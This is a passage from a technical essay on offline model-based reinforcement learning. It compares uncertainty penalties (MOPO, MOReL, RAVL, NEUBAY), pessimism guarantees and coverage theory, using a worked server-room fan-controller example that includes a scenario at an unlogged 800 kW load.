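where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the policy's simulated run. The factor of 2 covers the penalty itself and the model error that it guards against. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. The behaviour policy should be one of these, because the model learned from its data.

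The guarantee is loose for a slow plant. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, $\lambda$ would be 99. In a server room where the best policy earns 100, an average model error of 0.001 per step would reduce the guaranteed return by 19.8.

In practice, no one can compute a $u$ that is certain to be at least as large as the error. MOPO uses the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune $\lambda$, which should be larger if $u$ understates the true error and smaller if $u$ overstates it.

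Many other methods use ensemble disagreement, the spread among the networks' predictions, as $u$. Suppose the networks for the server room predict an average reward of 1.3 at 40% fan speed and 1.0 at 70%, and that they disagree by 0.2 at 40% and not at all at 70%. The controller chooses 70% only if 1.3 − 0.2λ is less than 1.0, so $\lambda$ must exceed 1.5. But the networks have the same design and are trained on the same log, so they may all extrapolate along the same straight line. If this reduces their disagreement at 40% to 0.02, $\lambda$ must exceed 15.

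A very large $\lambda$ can make the controller reject a real improvement. The true advantage of 70% over 80% is 0.1 per step. With $\lambda$ at 15, the controller would go back to 80% if the networks disagreed by just 0.007 more at 70% than at 80%, which could easily happen if 70% were rare in the log. With $\lambda$ at 1.5, the extra disagreement would have to reach 0.067. The right $\lambda$ depends on how wrong the networks are at 40%, and the log contains no information about that.

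Yu and colleagues tested whether MOPO could go beyond its data. They took records of a running robot and changed the reward to favour jumping. MOPO's average return was 4,017, while the best logged episode would have earned 1,809 and the best behaviour-constraint method reached 1,070. On a similar task for a four-legged robot, MOPO's lead over the best behaviour-constraint method was smaller, 2,531 to 2,333.

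In both tasks, the robot's actions took it to new states. A fan controller's actions do not change the server load, and a five-step rollout covers only 25 minutes. Rollouts that start from logged loads of 400 to 600 kW would therefore hardly ever reach 800 kW, and the penalty would have no effect at that load.

MOPO performed poorly on data from a single, moderately skilled policy. On such data from the walking robot, it scored 17.8, while BRAC-v, a behaviour-constraint method, scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these data vary too little for the model to generalize well, which would also be a problem with a PID log.

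### MOReL: ending the run

MOReL replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. It classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown, according to the largest difference between any two networks' predictions:

$$\text{unknown if}\quad \max_{i,j}\, \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert > \text{threshold}$$

An unknown pair sends the simulated plant to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays permanently and earns $-\kappa$ at every step. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and $\kappa$ is 1. If the networks disagree by 0.2 at 40% fan speed, choosing that speed earns the predicted 1.3 once and −1 at every later step. Its Q-value is 1.3 − 99, or −97.7, while the Q-value of 70% is 100. But if the networks disagree by 0.02, the pair counts as known and incurs no penalty. A large enough $\lambda$ would still correct MOPO's choice in this case, whereas MOReL would need a lower threshold.

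Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model cannot exceed its real value by much, provided the model is accurate for every pair the detector classifies as known. In their robot experiments, the value in the model closely followed the real return and never rose far above it. The loss compared with the best possible policy depends on how soon that policy would reach an unknown pair. At a discount of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound on this part of the loss is 200 times 0.99 to the power of the number of steps before that happens. The bound is about 11 if the best policy stays within known pairs for a day, but 177 if it leaves them after an hour, and a bound of 177 would guarantee nothing in the server room.

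Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar conditions. Kidambi and colleagues report better results for the cut-off, with average D4RL scores of 64.4 for MOReL, 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) points out that MOReL's scores came from a newer version of the data sets, with better logged behaviour.

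The framework in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can combine MOReL's terminal state, MOPO's penalty and the policy update of COMBO, a model-based extension of CQL. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rollouts also end in unfamiliar regions, but the terminal state gives a reward of 0 instead of a negative one. That is pessimistic only if normal operation is worth more than 0. If the reward were the negative of fan power, steady running at 80% would be worth −2,560, and the terminal state, worth 0, would be the best available outcome. An operator would have to add a constant to the reward before using such a rule.

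### How well disagreement tracks the error

Lu and colleagues compared six uncertainty penalties with the models' true error on the running and hopping robots. In one test, they trained models on one D4RL data set and measured their errors on data that other policies had collected from the same robot. In a harder test, they looked for errors that a controller would exploit. They trained policies in the model without any penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed each of the model's steps in the real simulator.

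The table shows the rank correlation between penalty and error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks the errors correctly, and 0 means it does not help rank them.

| Penalty | Running robot, other data | Running robot, exploited model | Hopping robot, other data | Hopping robot, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
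| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble's standard deviation, which combines the networks' disagreement with the spread each one predicts, had the highest correlation in all four columns. On the running robot, every useful penalty became less reliable once a policy had exploited the model. Lu and colleagues conclude that better penalties are needed for the errors that training produces.

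They also tested the penalties as alarms for the largest 1% of errors. When one of these errors was paired with an ordinary prediction, the ensemble's standard deviation was higher for the error 93% of the time. But its average precision, a measure of how many alarms are correct, was only 0.25. A threshold low enough to catch most large errors would therefore also reject many good predictions.

The penalties were worse at detecting distance from the log than at detecting model error. For the largest 10% of cases, the same comparison gave 79% for distance and 90% for model error. Lu and colleagues think this may be a strength, because the model may predict accurately in some states far from the data, and a controller could safely use those states. It also means that low disagreement is not evidence that the log contains anything similar.

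The best settings varied widely. MOPO's original experiments set $\lambda$ and the rollout length each to 1 or 5. An automated search by Lu and colleagues chose values of $\lambda$ from 0.21 to 39 and rollouts of 5 to 47 steps, depending on the robot and data set. The search raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2. A single setting for all 12 data sets, with $\lambda$ adjusted automatically, reached 49.0, which is the more relevant figure for an operator who has no simulator for comparing settings.

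A penalty on simulated steps can also miss problems that arise only on the real plant. In *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared the steps that hopping-robot controllers took in the learned model with those they took in the simulator that stood in for the real plant. With MOPO and the later method MOBILE, the steps in the model resembled the log, but the controllers still reached unfamiliar states in the simulator. Zhou and colleagues add a classifier that learns to distinguish logged steps from those in the model, and a term that favours policies that behave the same in the model and the plant. They exclude plants whose dynamics change over time, so the method addresses unfamiliar states caused by the controller, but not those caused by a new load or a failing pump.

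### States at the edge of reach

Offline model-based reinforcement learning can fail even with a perfect model. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the robots' real simulator and changed nothing else. Performance collapsed on most of the data sets.

The cause is the short rollouts. Suppose the warmest air in the server room's log is 24°C, and the lowest fan speed warms it by at most 0.2°C per step. In a five-step rollout, the air can reach at most 24.8°C after four steps and 25.0°C after five, so temperatures between 24.8°C and 25.0°C can occur only at the last step. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states.

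The training target for the fifth step is its reward plus the discounted Q-value of the state where the rollout ends. If the rollout ends with the air at 24.9°C, the target uses the Q-value at that temperature, but no simulated step starts there, so training never corrects it. If that Q-value is too high, the error spreads to the fourth step, then the third, and the policy starts to steer the air toward 24.9°C. The same mechanism inflated the value of 40% fan speed, but here the data are missing for a state instead of an action.

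Uncertainty penalties can't stop Q-values from exploding when the learned model is perfect. Its networks would all make the same prediction, so a penalty based on their disagreement would be zero. Sims and colleagues also found that inflated rewards didn't explain the explosion. The rewards would have had to be around 100 million, but those in the simulated data stayed below 10.

The researchers isolated the mechanism in a small problem in which a point moves around a plane. Rollouts lasted 10 steps, and full episodes lasted 30. The Q-values grew without limit even though the model was exact. When the researchers supplied correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, the controller learned successfully.

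Their remedy is reach-aware value learning (RAVL). It trains an ensemble of Q-networks as well as the plant model and uses the lowest estimate in every target:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

The Q-networks tend to agree in states from which many simulated steps start and disagree in edge-of-reach states, where they have had no training. Taking the minimum of their estimates therefore lowers the value of edge-of-reach states most. RAVL also includes a term that keeps the Q-networks different from one another. The table compares RAVL with MOBILE.

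| Data set | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopping robot, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopping robot, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walking robot, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walking robot, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

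Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing uncertainty partly corrects the edge-of-reach problem too. An operator who improved the plant model could therefore make the controller worse, because the penalty would shrink.

RAVL alone does not protect against a wrong model. In the server room, it would simulate 40% fan speed many times and train every Q-network on the predicted reward of 1.3. The Q-networks would then give similar estimates, and the controller would choose 40%. Sims and colleagues note that models of the standard robot tasks are highly accurate, and they suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where model errors matter more.

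### A building model that measures distance from its data

Model errors matter in buildings. Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, trained an ensemble of models on 3.4 years of data from the rule-based controller of a simulated five-zone office. The ensemble's temperature error averaged only 0.29°C but consistently exceeded 1°C when a zone was above 32°C, which rarely happened in the training data.

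Even with nearly four years of records, 2.1% of predictions were still wrong by more than 2°C, an error that would normally suggest a faulty sensor. The large errors also came in runs, with 68 to 89% of them directly following another, so a controller that relied on the model could make poor decisions for a long time.

Their system, CLUE, replaces the ensemble with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts by comparing a new situation with logged ones. It measures the similarity of two situations with a kernel, which for a single fan speed is

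$$k(x,x') = \theta \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale $\ell$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $\theta$ is the model's variance before it is fitted to any data. The variance falls towards zero near logged points and returns to $\theta$ far from them, whatever trend those points follow. This avoids the failure in which every network in an ensemble extends the same straight line and so gives the same wrong prediction.

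But the result depends heavily on the length scale. The table shows the remaining variance, as a share of $\theta$, for a noise-free process with two logged points, one at 70% and one at 80% fan speed.

| Fan speed | Length scale of 10 points | Length scale of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 60% | 55% | below 0.1% |
| 40% | almost 100% | 0.7% |

With the longer scale, the model's variance at 40% would be very small, so a penalty based on it would have little effect. A log with only two nearby speeds is a poor basis for choosing the scale. CLUE therefore learns starting values for its kernel from other buildings and then adjusts them with data from the target building.

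CLUE plans with the model instead of training a policy in advance. At each step, it simulates many sequences of temperature settings and discards those whose first action is too uncertain. It penalises uncertainty in the remaining sequences, or switches to the building's default controller if none remain. In simulations using weather from three cities, CLUE reduced comfort violations by an average of 12.07% compared with earlier model-based methods, with similar energy use.

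CLUE needed seven days of data from the target building, plus data from other buildings, while the earlier ensemble method needed 183 days. CLUE also adds each new reading to its data while it runs, so it isn't a purely offline method. Because Ding and colleagues changed both the model and the planner, the reduction in violations does not show how much the better uncertainty estimates contributed.

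### Averaging over plausible models

A penalty treats uncertainty as a cost even when the untried action might be better. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, replace it with a Bayesian approach, which assigns a probability to each plant model that fits the log. A pessimistic method chooses the policy with the best return in the worst plausible model, or something close to it. A Bayesian method chooses the policy with the best average return:

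$$\text{pessimistic: } \max_\pi \min_m J(\pi,m) \qquad\qquad \text{Bayesian: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_m\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi,m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$. The Bayesian policy also has a memory of events since it took over, so it can infer which model fits the real plant and adapt.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The log covers only one arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the controller always pulls that arm. The Bayesian controller briefly tries the other arm, then keeps pulling whichever pays more. It loses slightly if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

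In the server room, such a trial could do damage. Suppose half the plausible models predict a reward of 1.3 at 40% fan speed, and half predict overheating and a reward of −20. Running at 70% permanently is worth 100. Trying 40% for one step, and keeping it only if it works, is worth 130 in the favourable models and −20 + 99 = 79 in the others. The average is 104.5, so the Bayesian controller would try 40% on the live plant. If the reward for overheating were −40 instead, the average would be 94.5 and the controller would stay at 70%. The reward must reflect the full harm of an overheated server. If every model in the ensemble predicted 1.3, the controller would run at 40% without having learned how to respond to overheating.

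The practical algorithm, NEUBAY, approximates the range of plausible models with an ensemble of 100 networks and uses one network throughout each rollout. It has no uncertainty penalty and instead limits overestimation with long rollouts. At a discount of 0.99, the Q-value at the end of a five-step rollout has a weight of 95% in the first step's target. After 512 steps, the weight is below 1%, so the target consists almost entirely of predicted rewards.

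NEUBAY still uses disagreement, but only to end a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. Most rollout limits in the experiments were far longer than MOPO's, often 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, rollouts became shorter, Q-values rose far above the actual returns, and the average score on 12 walking and running data sets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

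The best pessimistic method scored 83.6 on those 12 data sets. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed its score, but a large one reduced it to 57.4. Across all 33 data sets in the study, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality sets and 5 of 7 medium-quality sets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality sets with narrow coverage.

A PID log is most like the narrow data sets, which come from more deterministic controllers. On nine such data sets, NEUBAY averaged 64.7, a version of NEUBAY without memory averaged 66.8, and the best pessimistic method averaged 73.3. Adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score on the hopping robot's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each data set by running the controllers in the real simulator.

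## What the theory of pessimism guarantees

Experiments with CQL, MOPO and similar methods suggest that pessimism often helps, and theorists have proved that it does under certain conditions. Their results include CQL's lower bound, MOPO's return bound, and a more general bound that shows which gaps in a log can harm the controller. The conditions matter as much as the results because plants often do not meet them.

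### Three fan speeds, one barely tried

This example involves a single decision, so no future values enter the calculation. Suppose the server room's log has 900 records at 80% fan speed, 400 at 70% and only 4 from a brief test at 60%. The reward varies between records with a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average over $N$ records has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. The table shows each average minus a margin of two standard errors.

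| Fan speed | Records | True reward | Average in the log | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 900 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 400 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 4 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A controller that picks the highest lower bound runs the fans at 70%, the best setting, and earns 0.30 more than one that picks the highest average, which runs them at 60%.

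The four records at 60% were lucky. An average of four such records would exceed 1.0 about 12% of the time. But if the plant had 20 settings like this one, each tried four times, at least one average would exceed 1.0 about 91% of the time. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem spurious correlation. The same upward bias inflates the maximum of several noisy Q-values.

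Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a similar example to show why the lower bound works. Let $R(a)$ be the true reward of an action, $R^-(a)$ its lower bound, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the chosen one. If the bounds are valid, then

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

The first step holds because the chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because no other action has a higher lower bound than the chosen one. The loss therefore can't exceed the gap between the best action's value and its lower bound. That gap is 0.04 here, and the shortage of data at 60% does not affect it.

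The rule does worse when the barely tried action really is the best. If 60% were worth 1.15, the controller would still choose 70% and lose 0.15.

### The bound along the best policy's path

Jin and colleagues extend this argument to a sequence of decisions with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). It covers a run of $H$ steps and works backwards from the last one. At each step $h$, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and picks the action with the highest result. The margin must be at least as large as the error in that estimate, for every state, action and step at once, with high probability. Then, from any starting state $s_1$,

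$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The left side is how much worse the learned policy $\hat\pi$ performs than the best policy $\pi^*$. The right side adds up the margins at the states and actions that the best policy would visit.

The proof splits the loss into errors along the learned policy's path and along the best policy's path. Subtracting a valid margin rules out overestimates, which are the harmful errors on the learned policy's path. Underestimates can still do harm on the best policy's path by making the controller reject a good action, but each underestimate is at most twice the margin.

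Suppose the best policy runs the fans at 70% for an hour, or 12 steps, and earns a total reward of 12. If the margin is 0.05 at every step, the loss is at most 1.2. If one of those steps passes through rarely logged conditions with a margin of 0.5, the limit rises to 2.1. The missing data at 40% speed do not raise this limit, because the best policy never runs the fans at 40%.

Jin and colleagues do not require the new policy to resemble the old one. A log of mostly mediocre operation can produce a good controller if it contains enough records of good decisions. When coverage of the best policy's path grows in proportion to the size of the log, the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded runs, so four times as many runs halve it.

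They also prove that no algorithm can remove this remaining uncertainty in general. The proof covers linear plants, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. For these plants, PEVI's loss is as small as any algorithm can guarantee, apart from factors that depend on $d$ and $H$.

Those factors are too large for the bound to predict a real plant's loss. The margin for a linear plant is proportional to $dH$, which is 23,040 for 80 features and the 288 five-minute steps in a day. Even if all 365 records for each time of day in a year's log were made under the same conditions, the margin would be about 1,200, taking the proof's unspecified constant as 1 and ignoring a logarithmic factor. The total reward for a day is at most 288. An operator can make better use of the bound to identify which missing data matter.

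### Covering one policy or all of them

Jiang and Xie use a coefficient $C_\pi$ to measure how well a log covers a policy. For each state-action pair, they divide the share of time the policy would spend on that pair by the pair's share of the log, and $C_\pi$ is the largest of these ratios. In the server room, 70% speed makes up 30% of the log, so a policy that always runs at 70% has a coefficient of about 3.3, if the states stay much the same. The coefficient is about 1.4 for a policy that always runs at 80% and infinite for one that runs at 40%.

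For any comparison policy $\pi$, the loss of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is the average return over the starting states, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $n$ is the number of records. The numbers of candidate Q-functions and policies are $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $\lesssim$ means that the inequality holds up to a constant.

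Without pessimism, $C$ is the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, so the log must cover all of them. A single candidate that runs the fans at 40%, a speed missing from the log, makes the bound infinite. With pessimism, $C$ is the coefficient of the comparison policy alone, so the log only has to cover that policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. The server room's controller can then match the policy of always running at 70%, even without data at 40%. If 70% made up only 1% of the log, its coefficient would be 100, and the same guarantee would take 30 times as many records.

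Covering every policy can be impossible even for an operator who chooses what to record. Suppose a plant has two settings and every sequence of settings leads to a different state. After 12 steps there are 4,096 sequences, and Jiang and Xie show that some policy's coefficient must be at least 4,096. Single-policy coverage requires data on only one good sequence. If the data don't cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds relative to any worse policy they do cover.

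These proofs do not carry over directly to neural networks. The candidate Q-functions must include the true one for every policy, and for the comparison policy they must also include the result of every Bellman update. A larger network can violate this last condition even when a smaller one satisfies it. PEVI also needs a valid margin at every state and action, which linear regression provides but a neural network does not. Practitioners often calculate a margin from the network's last layer, but Jiang and Xie point out that this breaks the guarantee.

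The guarantee also depends on which quantity the algorithm is pessimistic about, such as return or regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy in a given model. Suppose two plant models fit the log. Running at 70% earns 100 in the first model and 40 in the second, while running at 80% earns 90 and 45. Running at 80% has the higher worst-case return, at 45 instead of 40, but running at 70% has the smaller worst-case regret, at 5 instead of 10.

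An operator may care most about not doing worse than the existing controller. Jiang and Xie describe a method by Bhardwaj and colleagues that maximises the worst-case improvement over a reference policy. The resulting policy is never worse than the reference, provided the true plant is among the plausible models. If the old controller always ran at 80%, this method would keep that setting, because 70% could earn 5 less.

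### Controllers trained on the wrong reward

Pessimism can keep a controller within the states and actions covered by its data even when the reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard data sets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 controllers, including those used to choose settings and test safety.

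In their main experiments, Li and colleagues compared five algorithms on 15 robot-arm tasks and 15 D4RL data sets from hopping, walking and running robots. Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic and train the policy against low Q-values that still roughly fit the log. The other three were CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a requested return and has no explicit pessimism.

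The table shows how many steps the hopping and walking robots stayed upright, out of a maximum of 1,000. Li and colleagues deleted the records of falls before training with wrong rewards, so the columns for the true reward also come from data without falls.

| Data set | Logged behaviour | ATAC, true | ATAC, zero | ATAC, negated | CQL, true | CQL, zero | CQL, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
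| Hopping, random | 22 | 567 | 714 | 959 | 17 | 42 | 6 |
| Hopping, medium | 457 | 840 | 1,000 | 998 | 504 | 595 | 962 |
| Walking, medium | 840 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 130 | 105 | 322 |
| Walking, mixed replay | 276 | 986 | 968 | 817 | 88 | 71 | 73 |

ATAC kept the robots upright far longer than the logged behaviour did, even when the reward favoured the opposite of the task. CQL mostly did not, but the wrong reward was not the main cause. With the true reward, CQL kept the walking robot upright for 991 steps on the medium data when the falls were left in, and for 130 steps when they were deleted. Li and colleagues suspect that training became less stable without the signals that mark the end of an episode.

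Li and colleagues' explanation is that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward the log contains, subject to staying within the logged states and actions over the long term. They call this tendency to stay within the log a survival instinct. Imitation lacks it, because an action that is common in the log can still lead out of the logged states later. The proof covers ATAC, PSPI, MOPO and MOReL, among others, but the list does not include CQL.

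Their theorem has three conditions:

- The log covers the best policy, in the single-policy sense.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- The data have a "positive bias", which means that any policy that stays within the log and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does well on the true one.

The learned policy then has a small loss on the true reward and a small chance of leaving the logged states. Both shrink as the data set and the degree of pessimism grow.

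The hopping data have a positive bias because an episode ends when the robot falls. Long episodes are therefore good ones, and a policy has to stay upright to remain within the data. The running robot's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so they have no such bias. On most of that robot's data sets, controllers trained on wrong rewards at best matched the logged behaviour. Wrong rewards did more harm on the mixed replay data, which contain many ways of staying within the log, so a varied log helps only if the reward is right.

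The results also depended on access to the simulator, because Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism for each data set and reward by running the controllers in it and comparing their true scores.

In the server room, a pessimistic controller trained on zero rewards would keep to fan speeds of 70% and 80% because the log contains no others. The servers would stay cool at logged loads, but the rewards would not favor 70%, which uses less energy. With negated rewards, the controller would choose 80%. Pessimism would protect the equipment in both cases, but saving energy would still require the right reward.

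Li and colleagues tested this kind of protection by deleting every unsafe record from data for simulated robots and vehicles. On one task, where a robot moves to a goal, ATAC and PSPI had normalised safety costs of 0.94 and 0.90, compared with 0.98 for the best specialised method. On another, where the robot moves in circles, their costs were 4.45 and 2.84, compared with 1.05. Deleting unsafe records is therefore not always enough, even in a simulator whose rules never change.

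### Where plants break the assumptions

**The margins are valid.** In the example with three fan speeds, a margin of less than 0.62 standard errors would make the controller choose 60%, and one of more than 14.4 would make it choose 80%. If the log had only 36 records at 70%, the controller would choose 70% only with a margin between 0.84 and 1.8 standard errors, so the margin of two used earlier would be too large. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), a study of rules for adapting medical treatment over time, also finds that PEVI is highly sensitive to the size of its margin.

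The example is also easier than a plant, because the standard error can be calculated from the number of records. For an untried speed such as 40%, the margin has to come from something like ensemble disagreement, which can be far too small. If it is, the guarantee fails, however long the log is.

**The guarantee assumes that the plant behaves as it did when the log was recorded.** Jin and colleagues let the old controller choose its actions in any way, but they require rewards and next states to follow the same probabilities in the log as in service. Scale in a chiller changes these probabilities. So does a power line outage, which alters the effect of every switch in a distribution network. If the controller's state includes the line's status, the outage is a state the log never visited. Otherwise, the log describes a different grid, and the margins can be too narrow.

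**The starting states resemble those in the log.** Jiang and Xie's guarantee concerns the average return over a given distribution of starting states. If 1% of starts occur in a heat wave and the controller loses 100 units of return in each, the average falls by only 1. PEVI's bound applies to each starting state separately, but it is large if the log lacks data along the best policy's path from that state.

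In the server room, the bound does not depend on the missing records at 40% fan speed, because the best policy avoids that speed. But no policy can avoid a heat wave, a failed line or a customer who raises the load to 800 kW. When the logs don't cover these conditions, every policy's coverage coefficient is infinite, and the guarantee has no valid comparison policy.

A few records of an emergency help only with the actions they contain. Suppose the six-hour cooling failure described earlier, which was logged only at 70% fan speed, recurs for three days the next year. For a policy that stays at 70%, the failure would take up 12 times as large a share of its time as it does of the log, so the policy's coefficient is 12, but a policy that switches to full speed has an infinite coefficient, even if it would work better.

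The survival-instinct theorem does not apply here for the same reason. Its constrained problem has a solution only if some policy can stay within the logged states. A hopping robot can do this by keeping its balance, but a cooling controller cannot if the outdoor temperature rises above the logged range.

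## What the controller does in a state the logs never contained

A controller trained with pessimism can still act confidently in a state the logs never contained, because the penalties apply only at logged states or at simulated states reachable from them. If the server load reaches 800 kW, which is outside both sets, the controller must still set the fans, and its training mostly leads it to choose a speed found in the logs. Whether that speed is safe depends on what has changed in the plant.

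### Three meanings of confidence

A controller can be confident in three senses. It can assign its action a high Q-value, which amounts to predicting a good outcome. It can command one definite setting. It can also act without warning the operators that the state is unfamiliar. A method that removes one kind of confidence can leave the other two in place.

Controllers are built to return a definite command in every state, including states the logs never contained. A controller that picks the highest Q-value returns a single fan speed whether the best two values are 100 and 60 or 100 and 99.9. An actor network returns one number per setting for any input. Neither has an output that marks a state as unfamiliar. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual offline policy as a static, final decision rule. The same function runs in every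 state, and training includes no way to correct its mistakes later.

### The server room at 800 kW

Suppose the air leaves the cooling units at 15°C and warms by 1.12 times the load in kilowatts divided by the fan speed in per cent. At 500 kW, the air reaches 22°C with the fans at 80% and 23°C at 70%, as in the earlier example. At 800 kW, it reaches 26.2°C at 80%, 27.8°C at 70% and 24.0°C at full speed. At that load, only speeds of about 90% or more keep the air below the 25°C limit, and the log contains none of them.

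Suppose the reward is again 1.0 at 70% fan speed and 0.9 at 80%, which makes it 0.7 at full speed, and any step with overheated air earns −20. At 800 kW, running permanently at 70% is then worth −2,000, and running at full speed is worth 70. But the logs cover only loads of 400 to 600 kW, where the air never overheated, so the reward depended on fan speed alone. Nothing in those records trains a Q-network to lower its estimates as the load rises. At 800 kW, its estimate for 70% will probably still be about 100.

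The table shows what each method would do at 800 kW if its networks generalized from lower loads and its penalty were strong enough to rule out 40% there.

| Training method | Fan speed at 800 kW | Air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a penalty | 40% | 37.4°C |
| BCQ, without adjustments | 70% | 27.8°C |
| TD3+BC, default strength | 77% | 26.6°C |
| CQL | 70% | 27.8°C |
| MOPO | 70% | 27.8°C |

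All four pessimistic methods do better than plain Q-learning, but the servers still overheat.

**Behaviour constraints.** BCQ draws candidate speeds from a generative model trained on speeds of 70% and 80%. With adjustments of up to five percentage points, its fastest candidate would be 85%, which gives 25.5°C. No candidate is safe, so even a perfect Q-network could not select a safe speed. TD3+BC penalises distance from the logged action, but the logs contain no action at 800 kW, so the actor's output there is entirely extrapolation.

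Extrapolation can also turn out well. If the old controller had raised the fans steadily from 70% at 400 kW to 80% at 600 kW, an actor that continued the trend would choose 90% at 800 kW, which would keep the air just below 25°C. A command for 70% would look just as definite, and the operators could not tell from the log which of the two was safe.

CQL's penalty applies only at logged states, but it indirectly does harm at 800 kW. Suppose CQL has lowered the value of full speed to 60 at logged loads because the log contains no example of it. The same network will probably assign full speed a value of about 60 at 800 kW too, far below the value of 70% speed. The controller would then not choose full speed, the safe action, because it was untried at lower loads.

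**Uncertainty-penalised models.** MOPO's simulated runs would not reach 800 kW unless engineers started some there. Suppose they did, and the networks disagreed by 0.5 at every speed, but the model still predicted no overheating. With a $\lambda$ of 1.5, every speed would lose 0.75 per step, or 75 in total. The Q-value for 70% speed would fall from 100 to 25, and that for full speed from 70 to −5. The penalty would remove the high Q-value, but the controller would still choose 70% because every speed would lose the same amount.

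A penalty on an untried action works because the controller can choose a different action. In an unvisited state, every available action is uncertain, and subtracting the same penalty from each leaves their ranking unchanged. If the networks disagree more about speeds missing from the log, the penalty moves the controller further towards 70% and 80%. *RAD* (2026) raises a related objection to CQL and MOPO. Both keep the policy within the distribution of its data, and in a new state the data may contain no example to guide it.

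The ensemble in a model-based method could flag unfamiliar states, but MOPO and MOReL use it only to train the policy, which then runs alone. CLUE, the building controller described earlier, keeps estimating its uncertainty during operation and hands over to a default controller when that uncertainty is too high. Operators of other controllers could keep an ensemble running to raise an alarm in the same way, although its networks may all make the same mistake. The networks also learn from the same logs as the policy, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) notes that data-centre logs from routine, rule-based control cover few states and actions.

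### How much performance depends on unfamiliar states

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) considers three possible causes of poor performance in offline controllers: inaccurate Q-values, a poor method of turning Q-values into a policy, and poor generalisation to the states a controller meets in service.

To measure generalisation, they compared the policy $\pi$ with a near-optimal expert $\pi^*$:

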